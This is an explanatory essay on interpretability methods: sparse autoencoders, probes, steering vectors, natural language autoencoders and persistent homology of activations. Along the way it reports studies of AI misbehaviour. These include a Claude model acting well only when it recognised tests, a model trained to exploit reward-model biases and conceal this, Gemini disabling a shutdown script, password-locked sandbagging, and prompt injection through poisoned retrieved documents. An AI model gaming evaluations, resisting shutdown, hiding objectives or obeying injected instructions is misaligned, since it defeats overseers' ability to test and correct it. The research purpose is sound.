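In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, according to Peng and colleagues, one classifier used Gemma 2 9B's activation at the text's last token, and another used an SAE's code for that activation. The team repeated the comparison with few training examples, with one answer much rarer than the other, and with some labels wrong. The SAE classifier did not outperform the ordinary one in any of these settings.

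Peng and colleagues suggest this is because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because discarding information sometimes helps a classifier. With only a few labelled examples, choosing among ready-made features could be easier than finding the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Scarce or mislabelled data should therefore have favoured the SAE, so its failure in those settings is more informative.

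The choice of baseline also affects the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast this study with one by Gallifant and colleagues, who reported good results for SAE classifiers on Gemma models compared with classifiers that used only the last token's activation. A classifier can instead pool information from every token in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooled SAE probes seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank when they added ordinary probes that learned how much weight to give each token. Some of the SAE's apparent benefit had therefore come from comparing it with a weaker way of combining tokens. Both studies examined pooling, so pooling alone can't explain why they disagree.

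*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts, using artificial texts with and without each concept. On Gemma 2 2B, four methods beat the SAE, including a linear classifier and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that SAE classifiers largely failed to be more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. The company's interpretability team had predicted that they would be, because a feature that represents the concept itself should depend less on quirks of the training examples. The team also got poor results when it used SAEs for unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model.

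### Steering towards a named concept

*AxBench* also tested steering. The model received a request such as "where should I visit today?" and had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its reply. Wu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the reply was fluent, answered the request and included the concept. To steer with the SAE, they strengthened the feature that best predicted the concept. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked better, as did training it on replies that contained the concept.

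Prompting has an obvious advantage here because companies train chat models to follow instructions, so someone who wants a chatbot to talk about a bridge can just ask it to. Prompting's success is weak evidence about whether the SAE's features are meaningful, but it matters a great deal to anyone who judges SAEs by their usefulness.

A comparison between two ways of editing activations avoids this problem. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards replying in a chosen language. One of their methods, difference-in-means, takes the average activation on one group of texts, subtracts the average on a contrasting group, and uses the result as a steering vector. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this method scored 84.5 and the SAE version scored 42.3 on a measure that combines using the right language with giving a relevant reply.

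However, the ordinary version steered at layer 20 and the SAE version at layer 25, both with a strength of 5. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the methods differed in which layers were available and how the settings were selected, so the gap in scores shows that one complete procedure beat the other but does not isolate the effect of using an SAE.

Some algebra shows why the layer matters. Any activation equals its reconstruction plus an error e, so averaging over texts in language A and contrasting texts B gives

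x̄_A − x̄_B = W_dec(z̄_A − z̄_B) + (ē_A − ē_B)

The bars denote averages. The left side is the ordinary steering vector. The term with W_dec is the vector an SAE would give if it used the difference in every feature. At any one layer, the two vectors differ only by the difference in average error. A large gap in scores at the same layer would suggest that the SAE had failed to capture much of the information about language, or that the procedure had discarded useful features. If the layers differ, the gap could also arise because layer 25 is a worse place to steer.

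The example Google DeepMind emphasises most comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his Google DeepMind team's change of direction, Nanda explains that the vector was the difference in activations between a prompt that mentioned a test and one that mentioned a real user. SAEs did no better than the vector from this single pair of prompts.

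In Templeton and colleagues' small comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, features had outperformed directions computed from a few examples. The small number of examples may not explain this, since the vector for Sonnet 4.5 came from only two prompts. Both tests covered too few concepts to show which method is better in general. But the Sonnet 4.5 case shows that researchers sometimes don't need a dictionary for a concept they can describe in a sentence.

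Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs can do well even when the concept is known. They cite increasingly positive results, including *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), and work in which SAEs did well once the comparison took cost into account. SAEs therefore only tend to do worse on known concepts in the published comparisons, and better methods for choosing features could weaken that tendency.

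### Finding concepts nobody had named

The clearest measured success in discovery is a method that Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025 for generating hypotheses about text. They start with texts paired with outcomes, such as headlines and their click counts. They train an SAE on embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole passage, and select the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then describes each selected feature, and the description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers.

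Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting raw entries of the embeddings, prompting a language model for ideas, or using older techniques based on topics and short word sequences. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. This evidence is stronger than a list of interesting features because it compares the method with alternatives. Movva also co-wrote the paper that proposes the distinction, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

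Other discoveries concern the language model itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose opening line mentions a carrot and ends with "grab it". Before the model began the next line, features were active for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that would end the line. This suggested that the model was planning its rhyme, and interventions confirmed it. The discovery depended on having a feature specific to rabbits. With only a feature for animals in general, the team could not have distinguished planning from a loose association with carrots. They used a close relative of the SAE, which Peng and colleagues count as the same kind of method.

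Researchers working with Google DeepMind came across another unexpected concept while studying why models make up facts. Some features were active on the name of a person or thing only when the model could recall facts about it, and others only when it could not. Steering with these features made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have responded that it did not know, or respond that it did not know simple facts. The researchers were not looking for a representation of what the model can recall, so they would have had no reason to build a probe for it.

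The same approach can show how models or datasets differ. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, in which the 13-billion-parameter version was better than the 7-billion-parameter one at reproducing archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would". Another study looked for features that predict which of two chatbot replies human raters prefer. In some of the data that companies use to train chatbots, raters often favoured toxic replies and rejected ones that stressed environmental sustainability. A developer who only checked for expected problems could easily miss these patterns.

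Researchers who find such patterns still have to rule out uninteresting explanations. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for SAE features that predict when two Gemma 3 models will answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They found many across eight datasets, then checked whether these features depended on the letter of the right answer, the layout of the prompt, the order of the options, or the topic or wording of the question. When they adapted an existing method for finding error-related features, 95.5 percent of the features it relied on failed this screen. Even with features that passed, changing the activations seldom corrected an answer.

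Researchers who investigate misbehaviour with SAEs also face too many features to read easily. Anthropic usually finds transcripts of worrying behaviour, looks for important features in them, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested, and then uses these features to monitor other transcripts or trace the causes of the behaviour. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 feature activations, many of them related to grammar or word choice.

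In the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream over each conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages. The 500-token reply would then produce only 100 activations. In one test, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. An ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

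Averaging discards detail. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a set of features and had to pick which of ten turns they came from, it was right 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 percent with ordinary ones, which often reveal particular phrases. But when it judged which set described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77 percent of the time. These preliminary results come from one small model and compare two kinds of SAE. They do not show that an auditor would learn more from either kind than from having a language model read the transcript.

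### Natural language autoencoders and a harder test of discovery

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the SAE's sparse code with written text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One describes an activation in fewer than 500 tokens, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. An SAE can describe an activation only as a sum of features from a fixed dictionary, and someone must then interpret each feature. An NLA's descriptions are already readable and can combine ideas freely. However, the model that writes them is powerful enough to add details that are not in the activation, whereas an SAE's encoder is a simple function of the activation.

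Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall as training improved the reconstructions. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the description included the name of a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they reappeared on several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as leads and check them by other means.

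For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions of activations well before the reply suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The team therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

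Peng and colleagues drew their distinction partly to explain existing results, so a discovery task they did not use is a better test of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a task on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The model was first trained on invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour, using different sets of tools.

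This task required discovering an unknown concept, yet SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. They revealed features for individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model's biases. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause even without access to the training data. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they did well with search alone, and adding the NLA did not help.

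The reason appears to be that the SAE's training text did not include the invented documents. In earlier work, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found that auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the altered model's own data but failed with one whose data lacked these documents. This fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that a concept needs to be common enough in the training text to get its own feature. An SAE can reveal a concept the researcher did not think of only if its training gave it a chance to learn that concept.

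The NLA had some advantage in this comparison. Its training text also lacked the documents, but it began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of them. An auditor of a real model could start an NLA the same way and have the same advantage. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

The test narrows but does not refute the claim that SAEs are good at discovering unknowns. Training an SAE on text that closely resembles the material under study, as Movva and colleagues do with headlines, largely avoids the coverage problem. A hidden objective is harder to find because the auditor may not know which texts would contain it or have access to them.

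### Where the laboratories stand

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping that they would provide an interpretable representation of any activation. The team reports that in the first six months after "Towards Monosemanticity", it learned little about whether this was possible. New designs reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned much more once it began testing SAEs on tasks such as detection and unlearning.

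The team now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A project should serve a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and the researchers measure progress with a proxy task that they can test objectively on current models. They try the simplest methods first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, they read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

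The Google DeepMind team gave SAEs a lower priority because the benefits did not seem to justify so much of the field's effort, but it still regards them as a powerful way to find things that researchers did not expect. It describes fully reverse engineering models as one bet among several and does not rule out that this could succeed with more time. Its argument rests partly on wanting research to be useful within about ten years. Someone who wants to understand neural networks for their own sake could accept all the evidence and still put more effort into SAEs.

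Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

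Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the shortcomings of SAEs. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch problems less reliably. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it acted.

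Some newer tools for this are much simpler than a dictionary of features. The October 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take far more compute to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use them in future pre-release audits to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested without saying so. But an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it infeasible to apply one to every token during a production model's reinforcement learning. They think SAEs or linear probes might still work at that scale.

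## The view that the shape of the whole activation space is what matters

SAEs, linear probes and natural language autoencoders all read activations one at a time. Some researchers instead study the positions of many activations relative to one another. Their main tool is persistent homology, which counts holes in a cloud of points. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of interpretability as "relational rather than compositional".

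### What a list of features could leave out

Suppose a model's activations for 12 prompts form a ring. An SAE gives each activation its own list of active features, but an analyst has to compare all 12 to see that there is a ring and which prompts are neighbours on it. If later layers use the arrangement, for example by moving activations around the ring, an analyst who reads the features one by one will miss part of the computation. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, may lie on circles in real models.

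The argument also applies to shapes other than rings. A layer applies the same weights to every input, so which inputs it can separate depends on how their activations are arranged. On the strongest version of this view, the arrangement carries the meaning, and features are just one way of describing positions within it.

Fay and colleagues also argue that persistent homology is more practical for comparing models. An SAE's dictionary is specific to one set of weights, so researchers cannot reliably compare dictionaries from different models, or from before and after fine-tuning. Persistent homology uses only the distances between activations, so researchers can compare its results even between models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions.

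### Counting pieces and loops

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching without tearing or gluing. Betti numbers are examples of these properties. The zeroth Betti number is the number of separate pieces, the first is the number of independent loops, and the second is the number of enclosed voids. A hollow sphere has Betti numbers 1, 0, 1. The surface of a ring doughnut has 1, 2, 1, because one loop runs around the ring and another around the tube. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) formally defines each Betti number as the dimension of a vector space called a homology group.

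A set of activations is only a collection of separate points, so it has no loops until someone connects them. Persistent homology does this as follows:

1. Measure the distance between every two points.
2. Choose a distance ε and join all pairs of points that are no further apart than ε.
3. Fill in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to each other, and a solid tetrahedron wherever four are. The result is called a Vietoris–Rips complex.
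4. Count the pieces and loops.
5. Increase ε from zero, and record the distance at which each piece or loop appears (its birth) and the distance at which it disappears (its death).

Each piece or loop gives one bar, which runs from its birth to its death, and the full set of bars is the barcode. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) explains that the method covers all values of ε because the counts at any single ε are very sensitive to small changes. Researchers usually treat long bars as real structure and short ones as noise.

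Take 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Points k steps apart around the circle lie 2 sin(15k°) from each other.

| Distance ε | Newly joined points | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.518 | none | 12 | 0 |
| 0.518 | adjacent points | 1 | 1 |
| 1.000 | two steps apart | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 | three steps apart | 1 | 1 |
| 1.732 | four steps apart | 1 | 0 |

The ring closes at 0.518. At 1.000 and 1.414, the new triangles cover only the area near the rim. At 1.732, the triangle that joins the first, fifth and ninth points covers the centre and fills the hole. The barcode has one bar for the loop, from 0.518 to 1.732. It also has 12 bars for pieces, of which 11 end at 0.518 and one never ends.

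### What the barcode keeps and what it loses

Rotating or shifting the circle doesn't change the distances, so the barcode stays the same. If the circle is ten times larger, every bar is ten times longer, but the ratio of the loop's death to its birth is still 3.35.

Uneven stretching, however, can change a barcode, even though a squashed circle is still topologically a loop. If the 12 points are squashed to a tenth of their height, the top and bottom of the ring come within 0.2 of each other and join before the ring closes. The barcode then has four short loops instead of one long one, and the longest lasts only from 0.500 to 0.534.

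The barcode also discards the labels, so a ring of weekdays and a ring of unrelated prompts can have identical barcodes. It does not record which way the ring faces in activation space or how far it is from the origin, so it does not provide the direction a researcher needs to steer a model.

The choice of distance also matters, especially in high-dimensional spaces. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) added random noise to points on a circle of radius 1 in a 50-dimensional space. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 in every coordinate, ordinary persistent homology could fail to detect the circle.

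The noise alone puts two points about 0.25 × √(2 × 50) = 2.5 apart, which is more than the circle's diameter. In the 12-point example, adjacent points would typically be 2.55 apart instead of 0.518, and points four steps apart would be 3.04 apart instead of 1.732. The loop's bar would shrink from 1.21 to about 0.49, and individual distances would vary by roughly 0.25 in either direction.

Damrich and colleagues had more success when they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distance by how easily a random walk along these links gets from one point to another. They tested this on artificial data and gene activity in cells, not on language models. Most topological studies of language models use straight-line distance, although activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The extreme values that Delisle and Tan found in some models could also dominate straight-line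 distances.

### Holes within a sentence

Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, carried out an early study of how topology changes as language models train. They treated each sentence as its own cloud, with one point per token, and sampled 2,000 sentences at each stage of training. To summarise a cloud in one number, they defined its perforation as

β₁ ln 2 + β₂ ln 3 + β₃ ln 5 + …

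where β₁ is the number of loops, β₂ the number of voids, and so on through the higher dimensions and the prime numbers. The surface of a doughnut has perforation 2 ln 2 + ln 3 ≈ 2.485. Because e^2.485 ≈ 12 = 2² × 3, and 12 has no other prime factorisation, the Betti numbers can be recovered from the total. The formula ignores how long each hole lasts.

Fitz and colleagues first studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Over about 20 passes through the training data, the perforation of the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens, while the perforation of the input vectors fell from the mid-teens to near zero. They found the same pattern in English, German and Japanese, but not when they trained the networks on randomly drawn words.

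In a 70-million-parameter Pythia transformer, perforation instead dropped sharply early in training and then stayed below 2, equivalent to fewer than three loops per sentence. In a convolutional network, where each unit connects only to nearby tokens, perforation settled between 3 and 6 in the middle layers. Fitz and colleagues believe transformers have few holes because their layers are fully connected. However, the LSTMs and Pythia were also trained on different text, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of architecture.

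This 2024 result counts against the topological view because it suggests that, in the kind of network behind GPT-4 and Claude, the activations of a sentence's tokens form a point cloud with almost no holes. Most later studies use a different cloud, in which each point is the activation at the last token of a different prompt.

### Following loops from layer to layer

A separate barcode for each layer cannot show whether a loop in layer 11 is the same one as in layer 10. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) used zigzag persistence to match loops across layers. At each layer, they linked every prompt to its four nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles these links formed. Between adjacent layers, they inserted a step containing only the links and triangles present in both. A loop that survives this step counts as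 the same loop in both layers, so its bar runs across layers instead of distances.

Suppose four prompts form a ring in layers 10 to 14, each linked to the next but not to the one opposite. If one link breaks at layer 15 and no other path closes the ring, the loop's bar ends there. A long bar means the prompts kept roughly the same neighbours through many layers.

The team studied four models with 32 layers each, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 16 sets of 500 prompts. In the early layers, many loops appeared and soon vanished, so the prompts were quickly changing neighbours. The longest-lived loops formed in the middle layers. The arrangement then changed little until the last two or three layers, which rearranged the prompts again.

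These phases roughly matched how much each part of the network mattered. The researchers removed five adjacent layers at a time and measured accuracy on a reasoning test. Accuracy dropped close to guessing when they removed early layers, changed little when they removed layers after the middle, and dropped again when they removed layers near the end.

Gardinazzi and colleagues also used the persistence of loops to choose which layers to remove, and compared the results with those of two methods based on how similar each layer's activations are to those of later layers. In 11 comparisons, their method scored higher in five, the same in three and lower in three. The persistence of loops can therefore be used to find layers that a model can do without, but simpler measurements work about as well.

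It is also unclear what role, if any, a loop among prompts plays in the model's computation. Gardinazzi and colleagues point out that the model processes each prompt separately, so it never processes the 500 activations together. The loop shows how the model arranges a chosen set of inputs, but no step of its computation takes the loop as input.

### Malicious prompts and 41 statistics

Fay and colleagues asked whether attacks on language models change the shape of the models' activations. In the main test, each user request came with a retrieved document, which contained hidden instructions in the poisoned cases. They analysed six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer studied, they drew 64 samples of clean activations and 64 of poisoned ones, with 4,096 activations in each sample.

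The team sampled the data partly to limit computation. A cloud of 4,096 points has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion possible triangles, and the dataset contained more than 62,000 examples. They computed only pieces and loops, not voids.

They reduced each barcode to 41 statistics. Thirty-five were the mean, minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile, maximum and standard deviation of each of five quantities: the deaths of pieces, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of loops. The other six were the number of bars, their total length and the evenness of their lengths, computed separately for pieces and loops.

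Poisoned activations usually had fewer loops than clean ones, and their loops appeared later and lasted longer. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, clean samples had about 155 more loops on average. The team calls this pattern topological compression, although the poisoned activations were more spread out. At the last layer of the smallest model, however, poisoned samples had about 136 more loops than clean ones, and in the 70-billion-parameter model, which samples had more loops varied from layer to layer.

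A second test used models trained to perform badly on certain questions unless the prompt contained a password. In Llama 3 8B, loops appeared later when the model was underperforming, at all five layers tested. In Mistral 7B, they appeared later in the two earliest layers tested and earlier in the other three. So the evidence for a signature shared by both kinds of attack is weaker than the evidence from poisoned prompts alone.

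The average death of the pieces was the statistic that best separated clean from poisoned samples. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, note that these deaths equal the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. The average therefore measures the typical gap between neighbouring activations and does not depend on loops. Poisoned prompts might have larger gaps simply because each contains a second, unrelated task, which makes them more varied.

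A simple classifier using a subset of the statistics distinguished clean samples from poisoned ones perfectly. On Mistral 7B, linear classifiers using raw activations were between 87 and 99.5 percent accurate at layer 1 and at least 99.5 percent accurate at layers 8 and above. But the linear classifiers classified one prompt at a time, while the topological one classified 4,096 prompts together, all clean or all poisoned. A linear classifier that is right 87 percent of the time would almost never be wrong if it took a majority vote over that many prompts. *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026) criticises the topological method for needing such batches and for using only the last token.

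The samples also overlapped. Drawing 64 samples of 4,096 activations takes 262,144 activations for each class, several times the size of the dataset, so many activations must have appeared in both the training and test data. This probably does not explain the result in later layers, where 30 samples of 100 activations were enough for perfect accuracy. Layer 1 needed at least 500 samples.

Fay and colleagues also analysed single prompts. They plotted each entry of the activation as a point, with its value in one layer on the horizontal axis and its value in the next layer on the vertical axis. In Mistral 7B, clean prompts produced more complex loops than poisoned prompts in early layers, but the reverse was true from about layer 12. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the entries, so it depends on how entries are matched between layers. But this analysis lacks an advantage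 of persistent homology, because rotating the residual stream would change the plot even though, as Elhage and colleagues showed, it need not change the model's behaviour.

### Watching a model during fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, June 2026) follows activations in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters as they learned from examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both. The researchers ran 250 prompts in each of three conditions and recorded the last token's activation at five layers. From each cloud of 250 points, they drew 64 samples of 160 points.

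They describe their 41 statistics as those of Fay and colleagues, but their own list has 19 for pieces, 21 for loops and one that compares the two, while Fay and colleagues have 10 for pieces and 31 for loops.

To measure the speed of change, the team matched the loops in one saved version of a model with those in the next and calculated how far the bars had moved. The speed rose, peaked and fell early in training. The peak came near step 20 of 300 in Gemma 3 1B and at step 5 or 10 of 400 in Mistral 7B. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, movement was significantly more concentrated in the first third of training than when the team shuffled the order of the saved versions.

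Simpler measurements, such as how far the centre of the cloud moved or how widely its points were spread, showed the same early burst. They soon returned to their usual level, while the movement of the loops stayed higher. This is some evidence that the barcodes contain information the simpler measurements miss, though it does not show whether the extra movement affects the model's behaviour.

The three base models, which had not previously been trained to follow instructions, refused only about 2 to 3 percent of harmful requests throughout, even as their activations changed. The change in next-token probabilities, a more sensitive measure, showed an early burst. The loops' speed peaked at the same time as this burst or one measurement earlier, so observing the shape gave at most five training steps' warning of a change that was also visible in the output.

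The team reports that the kinds of training data left distinguishable traces by the end of training, but it had only one run for each kind, so its permutation test could not assess the difference. For the early phase, it had three runs of each kind in three of the models, and the kinds were statistically indistinguishable, with p-values from 0.92 to 0.998.

Malhotra and colleagues also found that treating the 64 overlapping samples as independent greatly exaggerated statistical significance, so they averaged them before testing. As another check, they computed barcodes for random points with no structure, using the same numbers of points and dimensions. These barcodes had about 238 loops, so a large number of loops is not by itself evidence of structure.

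The lengths of the random points' piece bars also had an entropy of about 5.07. Entropy is highest when all the bars are equally long, and 160 points give 159 finite bars, so the maximum is ln 159 ≈ 5.07. We would expect an entropy near the maximum if nearly all distances in a high-dimensional space are similar, as in the noisy circle. The fine-tuned models' entropies were also close to 5.07, so entropy alone could hardly distinguish their activations from noise.

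### From shapes to concepts and behaviour

Researchers could try to describe a loop by reading the prompts around it, much as they describe SAE features. However, many different rings of prompts can trace the same loop, and the barcode does not specify a particular ring. Fay and colleagues did not try to interpret their loops.

Ruppik, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Local Topology Measures of Contextual Language Model Latent Spaces*, studied small neighbourhoods in the activation space of RoBERTa, an older language model. Each neighbourhood consisted of the 128 vectors nearest to a token. The neighbourhood of "cheap" in a request for dinner, for instance, might include other uses of the word, synonyms such as "inexpensive", and related words such as "restaurant". A classifier was better at finding important terms in dialogues when it used a topological summary of this neighbourhood as well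 as the token's own vector. They caution that the choice of text from which the neighbours come may greatly affect the result, and note that the computation required limits the size of the neighbourhood.

Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing whether shape can help control a model. They studied questions that are ambiguous or lack necessary information. They treated the tokens of each question as a cloud of points and summarised the cloud's pieces and loops in seven numbers. A classifier using these numbers scored an average of 78.6 percent across eight models at detecting ambiguous questions, compared with 75.5 percent for one using seven selected neurons. The neuron classifier did better in three of the models.

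To steer the model on a new question, the team looked up earlier questions whose seven numbers were similar. The model had handled some of these well, by asking for clarification or declining to guess, and had simply answered the others. The team steered with the difference in means between the two groups. This raised the share of acceptable responses to 51 percent, averaged over two models and two datasets, compared with 27 percent for a vector restricted to seven neurons.

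The topology only selected the examples, and the edit itself was an ordinary direction in activation space. Unlike the edit, the comparison vector was also the same for every question and changed far fewer entries of the activation. Selecting questions by the similarity of their raw activations, or at random, would show how much the topology contributed.

*Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) acts on shape more directly by adding to the training objective a term based on the pieces in the barcode. This changes the model's weights as well as the spacing of its activations, so a difference in behaviour would not show that the spacing caused it. A more direct test would keep the weights, average activation and overall spread fixed, open or close a loop in the activations, and measure the effect on the output.

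## Are concepts single directions or curved surfaces?

A barcode does not record what each point on a loop or curve in activation space stands for, but researchers know this for a few concepts, such as days of the week and whole numbers. They can therefore move an activation from one point to another and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

An SAE feature has one direction and a variable strength, which suits a concept that varies in degree, such as sarcasm. It suits days of the week less well, because they repeat in a cycle and Tuesday is not a stronger version of Monday. A model could give each day an unrelated direction, or it could arrange the days in a circle so that neighbouring days have similar activations. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. It usually lies in a subspace of a few dimensions. An activation can still be a sum of several such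 parts, so feature manifolds conflict only with the claim that every concept has a single direction.

### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) first defines when several dimensions belong to one concept. A group of dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with dog breeds. A circle can't be split in either way. However it is rotated, knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values, so the two positions don't vary independently.

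They used SAEs to look for such groups. An SAE should need several features with similar directions to cover a circle, so they clustered features by direction, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, and inspected the results. In GPT-2 they found circles for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. They found few other interpretable shapes and did not know why.

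To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The team then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. At other positions in the plane, the answer depended on the angle.

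They also compared a circle fitted directly to Mistral's layer 8 activations with one fitted in the plane the SAE found. At layer 8, the direct fit worked slightly better, favouring the new answer by an average of 2.58 points compared with 2.01. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still favoured the new answer by 2.32 points, but the direct fit no longer worked. In this case the SAE found the more robust plane, even though no single feature in it represented the circle.

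The interventions show that later layers use the starting day encoded in this plane, but they don't show that the model adds days by moving around the circle. GPT-2 also has these circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama represents cyclic concepts on a circle but computes with them using ordinary base-10 addition.

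### A helix for numbers

There is better evidence that models compute with a curved shape when they add numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of these terms, where each weight is a vector:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

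The first term moves along a straight line as the number a increases. Each cosine and sine pair goes around a circle once every T numbers, so the whole shape is a kind of helix. The numbers 27 and 37 share a position on the circles with T = 2, 5 and 10, but differ on the circle with T = 100 and along the line.

With numbers in this form, a model can add by adding angles, as on a clock face. On the circle for 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 27 lies at 252 degrees and 35 at 180 degrees. To add 27 and 35, the model adds these angles to get 432 degrees, which is the same as 72 degrees, the position of 2, the last digit of 62. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into scores for the possible answers.

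Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix fit with activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's score at the best layer. The PCA column uses the nine main directions of variation in place of the helix's nine terms.

| Task | Entire activation | PCA | Helix |
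|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than PCA and almost as well as the entire activation. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. PCA did better on the other three tasks, so the activations probably contain useful structure that the helix leaves out.

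### A curve for counting characters
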